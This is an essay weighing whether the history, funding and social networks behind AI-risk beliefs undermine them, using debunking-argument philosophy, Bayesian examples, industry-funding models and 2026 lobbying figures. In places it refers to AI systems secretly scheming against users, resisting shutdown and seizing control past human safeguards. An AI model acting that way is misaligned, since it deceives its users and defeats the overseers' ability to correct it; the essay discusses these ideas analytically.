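The table sets each critic's claim beside the stage that the evidence reaches.

| Critic | Claim | Stage it asserts | Evidence offered | Stage the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres, quoted by Jaiswal | "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race" | Formulation and funding of the goal of AGI | Leading figures' writings, reporting on money, histories of eugenics | Funding and amplification of AGI; formulation only in part |
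| Torres, speaking to Hendrix | AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement" | Formulation and institutionalization of AI safety | Ten years as a member, founders' connections | Institutionalization |
| Torres in Salon | Doomers did most "to accelerate the race to build AGI" | Funding and amplification of AGI | Investments, the Summit, forum posts, Altman's remarks | The same |
| Ahmed, speaking to Hendrix | Members' practices "socially reproduce their ideas" | Amplification and institutionalization | Forums, forecasts, papers, prizes | The same |
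| Silva and Oduro | Neglect of racism is "a feature of the communities' intellectual roots" | Formulation | Count of conference papers, 2020–2025 | Institutionalization |
| Becker, quoted by Maréchal | "the ideology of technological salvation" | Formulation of the hope for AGI | Believers' hopes of immortality | Motives for building AGI |
| Loi and colleagues | The ideas "align well with Silicon Valley's technological ambition" | Funding and amplification | Grants, a Senate fellowship | The same, though influence is unproven |
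| Maréchal | Big Tech is "in thrall to an AI cult" | Amplification of AGI | A share offering, Musk's statements | Amplification and funding of AGI |
| Sacks | "regulatory capture" | None, since it concerns present interests | An AI company's chief proposed the rules | None |

The critics who write about funding and spread have evidence that matches their claims. But four of the claims in the table are about formulation, or how the ideas began, and they rest mostly on evidence about the people who hold those ideas now.

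### A culture without an address

Gebru and Torres have a good answer to this way of sorting, because their claim is about a culture, which can exist in more than one place. Torres told Hendrix that the vision came from white men "at elite universities like Oxford and in Silicon Valley". Pointing out that Bostrom wrote in Oxford therefore confirms the claim, and the Atlanta connection doesn't contradict it. The money doesn't matter much either, because in Torres's account the bundle has held together since the late 1980s, long before Thiel gave the Singularity Institute anything. Showing that the arguments are older than the donations therefore doesn't answer Gebru and Torres, though it may answer other critics.

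The record supports these critiques for two of the four core arguments, instrumental convergence and orthogonality. Yudkowsky sent his account of convergent subgoals to the Extropians list before its official launch, and Bostrom had helped to found a transhumanist association before he wrote about machines with arbitrary goals. Both men belonged to the transhumanist culture and wrote partly for other members, so it is hard to deny that transhumanism had a part in these two arguments.

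The answer works much less well for the other two, Wiener and Good, who published in the 1960s, a generation before the bundle began. Torres could start the history earlier, with the eugenicists who first imagined a successor to humanity, but would then have to show that Wiener or Good took something from them, since living in the same century isn't enough. Bristow and colleagues, who try to be fair to both camps, say the alignment community has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control, although members of one epistemic community now make up much of it.

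This culture also does not easily explain the fear, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom both began by wanting superintelligence soon. If the culture alone had determined their views, they would probably have stayed optimistic. Gebru and Torres could reply that the culture always included a fear of apocalypse alongside its hopes, and they may be right. The Extropians' earliest messages, if anyone finds them, would be the place to check.

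## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

If the Extropians' earliest messages turned up and were full of dread, critics could better explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to fear AI. But they would still need a reason to think this explanation makes the fear less likely to be correct.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", or how someone arrived at a theory, from the "context of justification", or whether there is good reason to accept it. A biography of Wiener might explain how he came to worry about machines with the wrong purpose, but it wouldn't settle whether he was right to worry, which is a matter of justification.

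Reichenbach wrote in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan (2019) writes in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that he seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. She adds drily that this history has no philosophical interest if his distinction is correct.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives a more recent example. Karl Marx may have had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and someone has suggested that the disease led to his views on alienation. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt those views on medical grounds. Anyone who wants to reject them has to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave.

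But some appeals to origins are sensible. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. If he had decided by flipping a coin, the flip would give him no reason for the belief, and he should drop it as soon as he remembered the flip.

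### What a debunking argument has to show

Kahane sets out the general form of an argument that uses a belief's origin against it. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something. The epistemic premise is that the process is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth about the matter. If both premises hold, the person isn't justified in believing it.

A successful debunking argument takes away someone's justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* illustrates this with a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who holds that belief and then learns that they have the virus should give up the belief, at least until they find another reason for it. But the virus has no effect on sunlight, which could still be dangerous.

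The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, yet nobody thinks this counts against relativity. The premise holds only if such a cause leaves no room for processes that do track the truth.

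Yudkowsky might never have thought about superintelligence if he hadn't met transhumanists. That would only mean that transhumanism steered him towards a subject, as musical ability did for Einstein. To count this against his beliefs, a critic would have to show that transhumanism did more, for instance that it would have led him to accept convergent subgoals however weak the argument for them was.

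People can also come to a belief for a bad reason and find good ones later. A student might join an AI safety group to make friends, start to agree with everyone, and only then work through Bostrom's papers. If the student now holds the belief because of the arguments in those papers, its social origin no longer undermines it. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the person's wish to keep the belief also determines which reasons seem good to them. Other people can find it very hard to tell which has happened, and the student may not know either.

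Debunking is most effective when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Kahane is writing about ethics, where this happens quickly. In AI risk, the nearest equivalent is probably a person's p(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. A reader can check whether instrumental convergence follows from its premises, but moving from that argument to an estimate of 3% or 30% takes a lot of judgement. Someone who picked up the number from friends may have nothing else to support it.

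Philosophers disagree about whether a belief's origins ever count against it in their own right. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

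As Vavova reads him, White thinks Cohen should be bothered only by the fact that intelligent people with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion. If White is right, telling someone that they believe in AI risk only because they live in Berkeley gives them no reason for doubt beyond the fact that many well-informed people elsewhere don't believe in it.

Vavova replies that a belief's origin can be a problem even when nobody disagrees with the belief, for example if a dictator had brainwashed everybody. In an imaginary experiment, volunteers watch a video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. They go home convinced that the therapy works. An email then tells them that the video gave half of them subliminal cues to read the data in a particular way. Each volunteer now has roughly a 50% chance of having misread the data, and can't dismiss that possibility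 by remembering how convincing the data seemed. The experimenter could conceivably have been tricked in the same way, but has no evidence of it and so needn't worry.

Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken. To judge whether they have such a reason, they have to set aside the belief and the arguments for it. Vavova rejects a stricter rule, that people should doubt everything they can't independently show to be reliable, because it leads to doubting nearly everything.

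By this standard, a Berkeley resident who would have dismissed AI risk if they lived in another city isn't in the volunteers' position. They would be if they learned that people in Berkeley hid their doubts to protect their jobs. They would also have reason to worry if the two cities seemed equally good places to think about AI but people there came to opposite beliefs, since at least one city must then be misleading people. But in that case, a sceptic who learned to dismiss AI risk in a department where everyone dismissed it has just as much reason to worry.

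Srinivasan adds that the two sides may disagree about what process produced the belief. A critic might say that she holds feminist beliefs because of a left-wing education. She would answer that she holds them because she has reflected on women's experiences, which her education helped her to do. Choosing between these descriptions requires already having a view about whether feminism is right. Similarly, a critic may say that an AI safety researcher believes what her community believes, while the researcher may say that she believes what Omohundro's argument implies. A history of the community alone can't settle which description is correct, because that depends partly on how good the argument is.

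### From 5% to 20% and back again

Believing something because other people do is very different from believing it because of an argument one has checked. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Without reading any of the arguments, they raise their estimate to 20% after discovering a community of apparently thoughtful people who are convinced that it will.

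A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To go from 5% to 20%, the person has to multiply the odds by 19/4, or 4.75. This likelihood ratio means they think the community would be 4.75 times as likely to hold this belief if it were true as if it were false. They might think, for example, that the community had a 95% chance of believing a true claim of this sort and a 20% chance of believing a false one.

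Now suppose a critic shows that the community would have believed the claim even if it were false, perhaps because its members want to feel important. The chance that they would believe it is then 95% whether or not it is true. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so the person should go back to the original 5%.

They shouldn't lower their estimate to zero, because the original 5% didn't depend on the community. To go below 5%, they would need evidence that the community is more likely to believe false claims of this kind than true ones. A story about vanity or money doesn't usually show that.

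A critic often has a weaker case. If the community would believe the claim 95% of the time when it was true and 50% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 1.9 and the estimate is about 9%. The community's belief is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the person thought.

Someone else might also move from 5% to 20% after working through an argument and finding that it holds up. Learning that the community would have believed the claim regardless gives this reader hardly any reason to change their mind, because the premises are as plausible as before. It still gives them a little reason, because people make mistakes when they check arguments. If the reader felt sure partly because so many others had looked for errors, they should give up that part of their confidence.

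Most people probably work through some of the arguments about AI risk themselves and rely on others for the rest. A reader might work out why a machine with almost any goal would resist a shutdown, but take other people's word for how quickly AI could improve itself. Facts about the AI risk community's motives would then weaken the second belief but have little effect on the first.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, similarly thought that an evolutionary explanation of a shared attitude didn't show that the attitude was unjustified. It only meant that nobody could defend the attitude by pointing out that everyone has it.

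Agreement can mislead even when nobody has a bad motive. Another of Kahane's examples is the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like. Philosophers generally treat it as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of those become professional philosophers. Similarly, people who find the case for AI risk weak are unlikely to make a career of AI safety. The field's researchers may largely agree because those who disagreed never joined, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

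### Judging the arguments by their believers

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, defended judging AI risk by the look of the people who believe in it. He gave this defense in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published it as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his website, Idle Words.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. Taking the inside view means engaging with their arguments. Taking the outside view, which he says "doesn't care about content", means noticing that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concluding that they are a cult.

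He then says that believers in superintelligence expect to conquer the galaxy and have found four routes to immortality, one of which involves backups of a simulated universe. In his view, they have replaced God with a machine that they plan to build, and they need money. He thinks the most outlandish ideas earn the most credit among them.

The outside view was only half of the talk. Cegłowski also argued against the premises. For instance, he argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, so a brilliant machine might write poems about paperclips instead of covering the Earth with them. That is an objection to orthogonality, and its strength doesn't depend on what the people who believe in orthogonality are like.

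His outside arguments have different purposes. When he says that AI risk appeals to religious instincts, he starts a debunking argument, but he doesn't show that believers would hold the view whatever the evidence. Elsewhere he asks what the belief does to people, and he introduces the whole list by asking what kind of person "sincerely believing this stuff" turns you into.

Srinivasan argues that Nietzsche and Foucault cared less about whether ideas were true than about what effects they had and whose power they protected. One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights helped to justify Western interventions and distracted people from growing inequality. Someone could accept Moyn's argument and still believe that people have rights. Similarly, worrying about AI may well make programmers grandiose, which would be a good reason not to put them in charge,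 but AI could still be dangerous. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) makes the same point using the physicist Leó Szilárd, arguing that people's opinions of his temperament should not determine the budget for nuclear security.

MIRI accepts that people should be more doubtful of an idea that looks cranky. But it holds that "argument screens off evidence from authority", so the speaker's appearance should count for little once someone has heard the reasons. A clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to insult as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second clown's statement can be shown to imply 0 = 1. The insult therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence about whether the statement is true.

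MIRI also argues that people taking the outside view would have rejected the Wright brothers, and Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that his work would save a billion lives. This argument is less convincing, because most people who promise to save a billion lives don't, and someone who knew only about the promise would have been right to doubt Borlaug. MIRI makes a better point when it argues that rejecting every unprecedented claim that turns out to be true is acceptable when people can test ideas easily, but could be fatal when they can't. A doubtful reader who puts the risk at 5% therefore still has a good reason to look further.

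MIRI adds that the surface appearances are pretty good, and names ten researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. For someone who can't judge the arguments, this list is much better evidence than clothing. But it also includes DeepMind's Shane Legg, whose old ties to Yudkowsky mean his opinion isn't independent of the community whose judgement is in question.

Cegłowski is most persuasive when he talks about himself. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night in Vermont, and sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He compares this with an experience the blogger Scott Alexander described in an essay. As a young man, Alexander believed every alternative history he read, and then every rebuttal, until he noticed that the histories contradicted one another.

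A reader like that would be persuaded whether or not the argument was sound, so being persuaded is almost no evidence that it is. The contradictions also give the reader an independent reason to distrust their own judgement, which is what Vavova asks for. MIRI's advice to "wade into the messy inside-view arguments" doesn't help someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones. But the same reader shouldn't be swayed by Cegłowski's objections either. They probably didn't think AI risk was a cult before anyone started persuading them, and they should go back to whatever they did think.

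A reader who can't assess an argument can reasonably judge it from the outside, as long as they look at things that would probably be different if the claim were false. A group's strange clothing is a poor guide. It is more useful to know whether specialists outside the group have examined the argument, and whether anyone accepted it without wanting to. Karnofsky is a fairly good example from the early years, since he accepted the danger while turning the institute down.

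It also helps to ask what would change a believer's mind. MIRI ends its reply to Cegłowski with five propositions, starting with orthogonality, and says it would be much more sympathetic to him if it stopped believing any one of them. An organisation could write such a list for show. But if critics refuted one of the five and MIRI's position stayed the same, even a reader who couldn't follow the refutation would learn something about why MIRI held its view.

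### Whose belief, and when?

A debunking argument explains why particular people believe something, so the cause it cites must come before their belief. Thiel's matching offer, which closed in February 2006, can't explain why Good believed in the intelligence explosion in 1965. It may help explain why someone believes in it now, if they came across the idea in something the institute could afford to publish because of Thiel.

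The table applies this test to one fact from each stage.

| Fact | Stage | Belief it might help to explain | Belief that came too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's years on the Extropians list, up to 2001 | Formulation | Yudkowsky's own in 2001 | Wiener's in 1960 |
| Thiel's matching offer, 2005–2006 | Funding | That of a reader who found the arguments through the institute's later work | Good's in 1965 |
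| The Singularity Summits, 2006–2012 | Amplification | That of someone who first heard the arguments at one | Bostrom's in 2003 |
| The growth of paid AI safety work after 2015 | Institutionalization | That of a researcher whose friends and employer all agree | Omohundro's in 2007 |

To debunk Good's own belief, a critic would need a fact about him from before 1959, because he had set out the whole argument by then. Even then, the critic would face the same problem as someone who dismisses Marx's arguments because of his skin disease. Good's paper is in print, so anyone can check the argument itself.

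Facts about a belief's early history can still matter to people who hold it on trust. Suppose someone today believes in AI risk because LessWrong users do, and those users believe in it because Yudkowsky does. If Yudkowsky would have believed in it in 2001 whatever the arguments, that person loses their reason for believing too, even if they have never heard of the Extropians. Someone who had worked through the argument for convergent subgoals would still have a reason to believe in AI risk.

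## Can funding mislead even if no single argument is bad?

Donors can mislead people without paying anyone to lie. If they support only some lines of research or publicise only some results, they change which arguments people come across, even if all of those arguments are sound. Someone who has checked the argument for convergent subgoals, for example, can still misjudge how dangerous AI is if they haven't seen the arguments on the other side.

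Funding could mislead people even though Yudkowsky and Bostrom held their views before the large donors arrived, because a donor who picks people for what they already believe doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

### How drug companies shifted a consensus

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case from medicine. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s some cardiologists hoped that suppressing these heartbeats with drugs would save lives. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse. His group counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

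Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle later found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept counting heartbeats kept their funding, published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method gradually became the default, even for people who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then, the drugs are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of patients, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

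Morganroth recommended the same method before and after the companies paid him. Many industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had changed which researchers did well, which was enough to mislead the field.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which money can't affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and withholding it. On average, patients recover 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it. Each researcher measures success a little differently, so each has their own success rates, scattered around those averages. A researcher whose method favours the drug might see patients recover 49% of the time with it and only 47% of the time without it.

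In each round, the researchers try whichever option they think is better, as often as their resources allow. They share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs using the rules of probability. Now and then a newcomer replaces one of the researchers and copies the method of another, most likely one who runs many trials.

Holman and Bruner then add a company that pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%, more than three percentage points over its true average. The researcher who sees 49% gets the money. Colleagues then see more of that researcher's results, and newcomers are more likely to copy the method. The community becomes less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowers the chance further. If everyone uses the same method, the company has no effect, because it can't favor one researcher's method over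 another's.

Adding a public agency that supports the most productive researchers makes the problem worse. The researchers the company favours are more productive because of its money, so they get the agency's money too. The agency helps only if it ignores the trials that the company paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, pointed out that no real company could know every researcher's success rate in advance. In their version of the model, the company learns from results as they come in and still disrupts the consensus. They found that a second funder who gave money at random seemed to counteract the bias.

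### Publicising only the convenient results

A funder can also leave the research alone and pay only for publicity. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, using the American tobacco industry as its example. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet emphasised studies that suited the industry and questioned the rest.

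In one model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, which works half the time. Policy makers start out sceptical and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine study in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients. By chance, about 26% of honest studies will record fewer than five successes. If twenty scientists test the treatment, the propagandist gets about five accurate but misleading studies in every round. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

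Larger studies leave the propagandist with much less to use. With 1,000 patients in each, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way. Having more scientists doesn't necessarily help, because a busy policy maker still listens to only a few of them, while the propagandist has more studies to choose from.

A propagandist who pays for new studies should make them as small as possible. Someone with money for 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures.

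People can have a similar effect without meaning any harm. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reported one study on each side. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked studies at random or reported them all.

Both models describe repeated experiments, and most of the case for AI risk isn't experimental. The models show how selection can mislead people, but not how much it has misled anyone about AI.

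### How large is the effect in real research?

In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). For harmful side effects the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from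 0.64 to 2.93, so the true ratio could be above or below 1.

The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on most standard quality checks, and they did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). So a careful reader who checked each study separately would probably have missed the bias.

Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may prefer to test products that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference without any bias. A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found results favouring the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Every trial in that comparison had some industry money, so it gives no baseline for independently funded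 trials.

### Seven good arguments out of ten

Evidence is filtered when someone chooses which parts of it other people see. Checking each part isn't enough, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose ten separate considerations bear on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and each either doubles or halves the odds. Seven double them, and an organisation that believes AI will cause a catastrophe publicises only those seven. A reader checks all seven, finds no mistakes and doubles the odds seven times, which multiplies them by 128. A reader who also knows that there are ten considerations, and that the organisation publicises every favourable one, can infer that the other three are unfavourable. Halving the odds three times reduces the multiplier to 16.

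If five of the ten considerations are favourable and the reader sees only those, the reader seems to have grounds for multiplying the odds by 32. The five missing considerations cancel this completely, so the correct multiplier is 1. The table shows the effect on a reader who starts at 5%.

| Favourable considerations, all publicised | Total considerations | Apparent multiplier | Correct multiplier | Apparent probability | Correct probability |
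|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 128 | 16 | 87% | 46% |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 1 | 87% | 5% |
| 7 | 20 | 128 | 1/64 | 87% | 0.08% |

The reader sees the same seven sound arguments in three of the four rows, but the right answer ranges from 46% to less than 0.1%.

In practice nobody knows the total number of considerations. Suppose the reader thinks ten and twenty are equally likely. Each consideration has a two-in-three chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a one-in-three chance if it is false, so a favourable one doubles the odds. Seven favourable considerations out of ten would be fairly typical of a true claim, and seven out of twenty would be typical of a false one. Allowing for both possibilities, the seven arguments multiply the odds by only about 1.3, which raises the reader's probability from 5% to between 6% and 7%.

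Filtered arguments are still worth considering, but finding out what is missing is much more useful than rechecking the seven. One way to find out is to ask the claim's best-informed opponents. The calculation also assumes that the considerations are independent. Real arguments about AI overlap, so multiplying by two for each one would be wrong even without filtering.

### Has this happened in AI safety?

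The conditions that Holman and Bruner describe all exist in AI safety. Researchers disagree about methods and compete for jobs and grants on merit, and a few large donors choose whom to support. Unlike the company in their model, the donors aren't selling a drug, and most of them probably fund what they think is true. But the company's motives don't affect the model's result.

The best-known complaint about funders came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who published a paper in 2021 criticising the methods of existential risk research. Cremer wrote that the published text was version 28 and had gone through about twenty reviewers, around half of whom the two had picked as likely sceptics. Some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars said privately that researchers who criticised central figures could lose their funding from effective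 altruists, and mentioned Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked the two for writing what they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

Cremer added that the two of them didn't know whether these fears were warranted. The account comes from one side of a dispute, and it doesn't identify anyone who lost a grant. But a fear can silence people even if it is mistaken. If would-be critics keep quiet, the funder never has to turn them down, and may sincerely believe there isn't much to criticise.

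The same donors have also offered to pay for criticism. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, answered Cremer by offering to fund critical work on the movement's ideas. In 2022 a fund financed by Bankman-Fried announced large prizes for arguments that would change its position on AI, but the fund collapsed along with his company. Open Philanthropy held its own contest the following year, and several of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less about AI. One argued that AI systems were unlikely to deceive their developers by default.

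Some people who worry about AI thought the first contest had attracted few good objections before it was cancelled, and concluded that few probably existed. The small number is some evidence for this, but sceptics may not have trusted the judges enough to enter. A prize also pays for only one essay, while someone who develops the case for AI risk can get a salary for years and train students, who correspond to the newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model. A fairer test would be to give several sceptics the same long-term support, perhaps choosing them by lottery from competent applicants, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's result suggests.

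*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a recent critique of the field, appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The article describes researchers who left universities, or never joined them, because AI moves too fast for ordinary peer review. They work at companies or at nonprofits with a small circle of donors, and often post their results on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

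The drawback of speed is that the people most likely to object may never see the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people using it. The paper warns that a tight-knit group of worried researchers may read too much into such behaviour, as researchers did fifty years ago when they thought apes were learning language.

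The article's clearest claim about selection by funders comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He thinks enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI systems compute their answers, is misguided and stems from the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, donors have spread a method much as the drug companies did. But he is worried about AI himself, so the dispute is about how to reduce the danger and doesn't suggest that funders have hidden reasons to doubt that the danger is real.

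Universities also discouraged people from voicing some arguments. According to Krueger, until quite recently most academics regarded research on AI's existential risks as "very fringe". A young computer scientist who found the arguments convincing had a good reason not to say so at work, just as Cremer's colleagues had reasons not to criticise the arguments. Moving the field back into universities twenty years ago might only have changed which arguments people kept to themselves.

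*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how separate the critics are from AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They mapped co-authorships among people with more than one paper. About 83% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

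The few connections between the two fields also depend on a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration arises because a few authors have a great many co-authors, which is common in science.

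The study didn't cover funding, and people can read each other's work without writing papers together. Also, many ethics researchers study present harms such as biased software and have no particular objection to orthogonality or instrumental convergence. The separation and the recruiting habits that Ahmed and colleagues described both make it easier for objections to go unheard, but neither finding shows how many objections there are.

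### The money on the other side

AI companies and their investors also pay to influence what people hear. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Some of these groups can keep their donors secret.

Not all of this money opposed regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, got much of its money from OpenAI's president and from investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups with backers like these wanted to block state rules on AI. The other network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and says it supports tighter rules. Its donors include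 Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written an AI regulation bill as a member of the New York State Assembly. He lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Lobbying is a smaller expense. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers eleven technology companies and their trade associations. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, gives half-year figures for four companies. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) adds a later figure for Meta. The table compares these sums with Manifund's estimate for AI safety.

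| Who spent the money | Period | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety funders (Manifund's estimate) | 2026, expected | About $1.85 billion | Research, training and policy work |
| AI developers, executives and investors (Campaign Legal Center) | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Political groups on both sides of AI regulation |
| Leading the Future and Public First (Sledge) | 2026 primaries | $50.7 million | Supporting or opposing candidates |
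| Eleven technology companies and their trade associations (Issue One) | January–March 2026 | $20 million | Federal lobbying |
| Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI (digi.no) | January–June 2026 | About $17 million | Federal lobbying |
| Meta (Gold) | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Federal lobbying |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Even so, AI safety funders expected to give roughly ten times as much in 2026 as the industry's donors gave to political groups, so the picture of a few poor researchers facing a rich lobby is out of date.

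The comparison is rough because much of the safety money pays for technical work that isn't meant to persuade the public, while all the campaign money is meant to affect who holds power. The companies could also spend far more. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

The campaign money doesn't seem to have won much agreement. By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it reported having $34 million in cash. Sledge links the industry's caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI groups backed then lost.

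The two sides' filters may not cancel out. In the example with ten considerations, they would if the safety organisations publicised the seven favourable ones and the companies publicised the other three. Someone who listened to both would then correctly multiply the odds by 16. But a company that wants to stop a state law can talk about costs or competition without publishing a good objection to instrumental convergence, so the other three considerations could remain unpublicised however much it spent.

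Reporting both sides equally wouldn't solve the problem either. A journalist who matched each argument for the danger with one against it would run out after three pairs. The audience would conclude that the arguments balanced, when the full set should have multiplied the odds by 16.

Companies may also be withholding evidence that AI is dangerous. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for anything unflattering. Expecting this scrutiny made people less willing to start some projects. Another former researcher there said the bar for claims about AI's benefits was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. Outsiders can't count unpublished findings, so they can't tell how many considerations are missing on that side either.

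## How does one risk argument fare when each premise is checked?

Outsiders can at least take a published argument apart and see which pieces depend on trusting the people who spread it. Philosophers have worked on instrumental convergence from both sides, so it is a good one to try. As an argument for danger, it needs four premises:

1. People will build capable systems that pursue goals.
2. For most goals, resources and continued operation are useful.
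3. Such systems will act on this, and go far enough to take control away from people.
4. Human safeguards may fail to stop them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out a longer version of the argument, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. One added premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. Another, which some philosophers deny, is that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe.

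### Will people build such systems?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the economic reason for expecting artificial agents. A language model on its own isn't much of an agent, but developers can connect it to software that takes an objective from a user, has the model write a plan, carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. Such a system can replace paid labour, so companies have a strong reason to build it.

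Readers can check this premise by trying OpenAI's personal agents, which browse the web, send email and buy things. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

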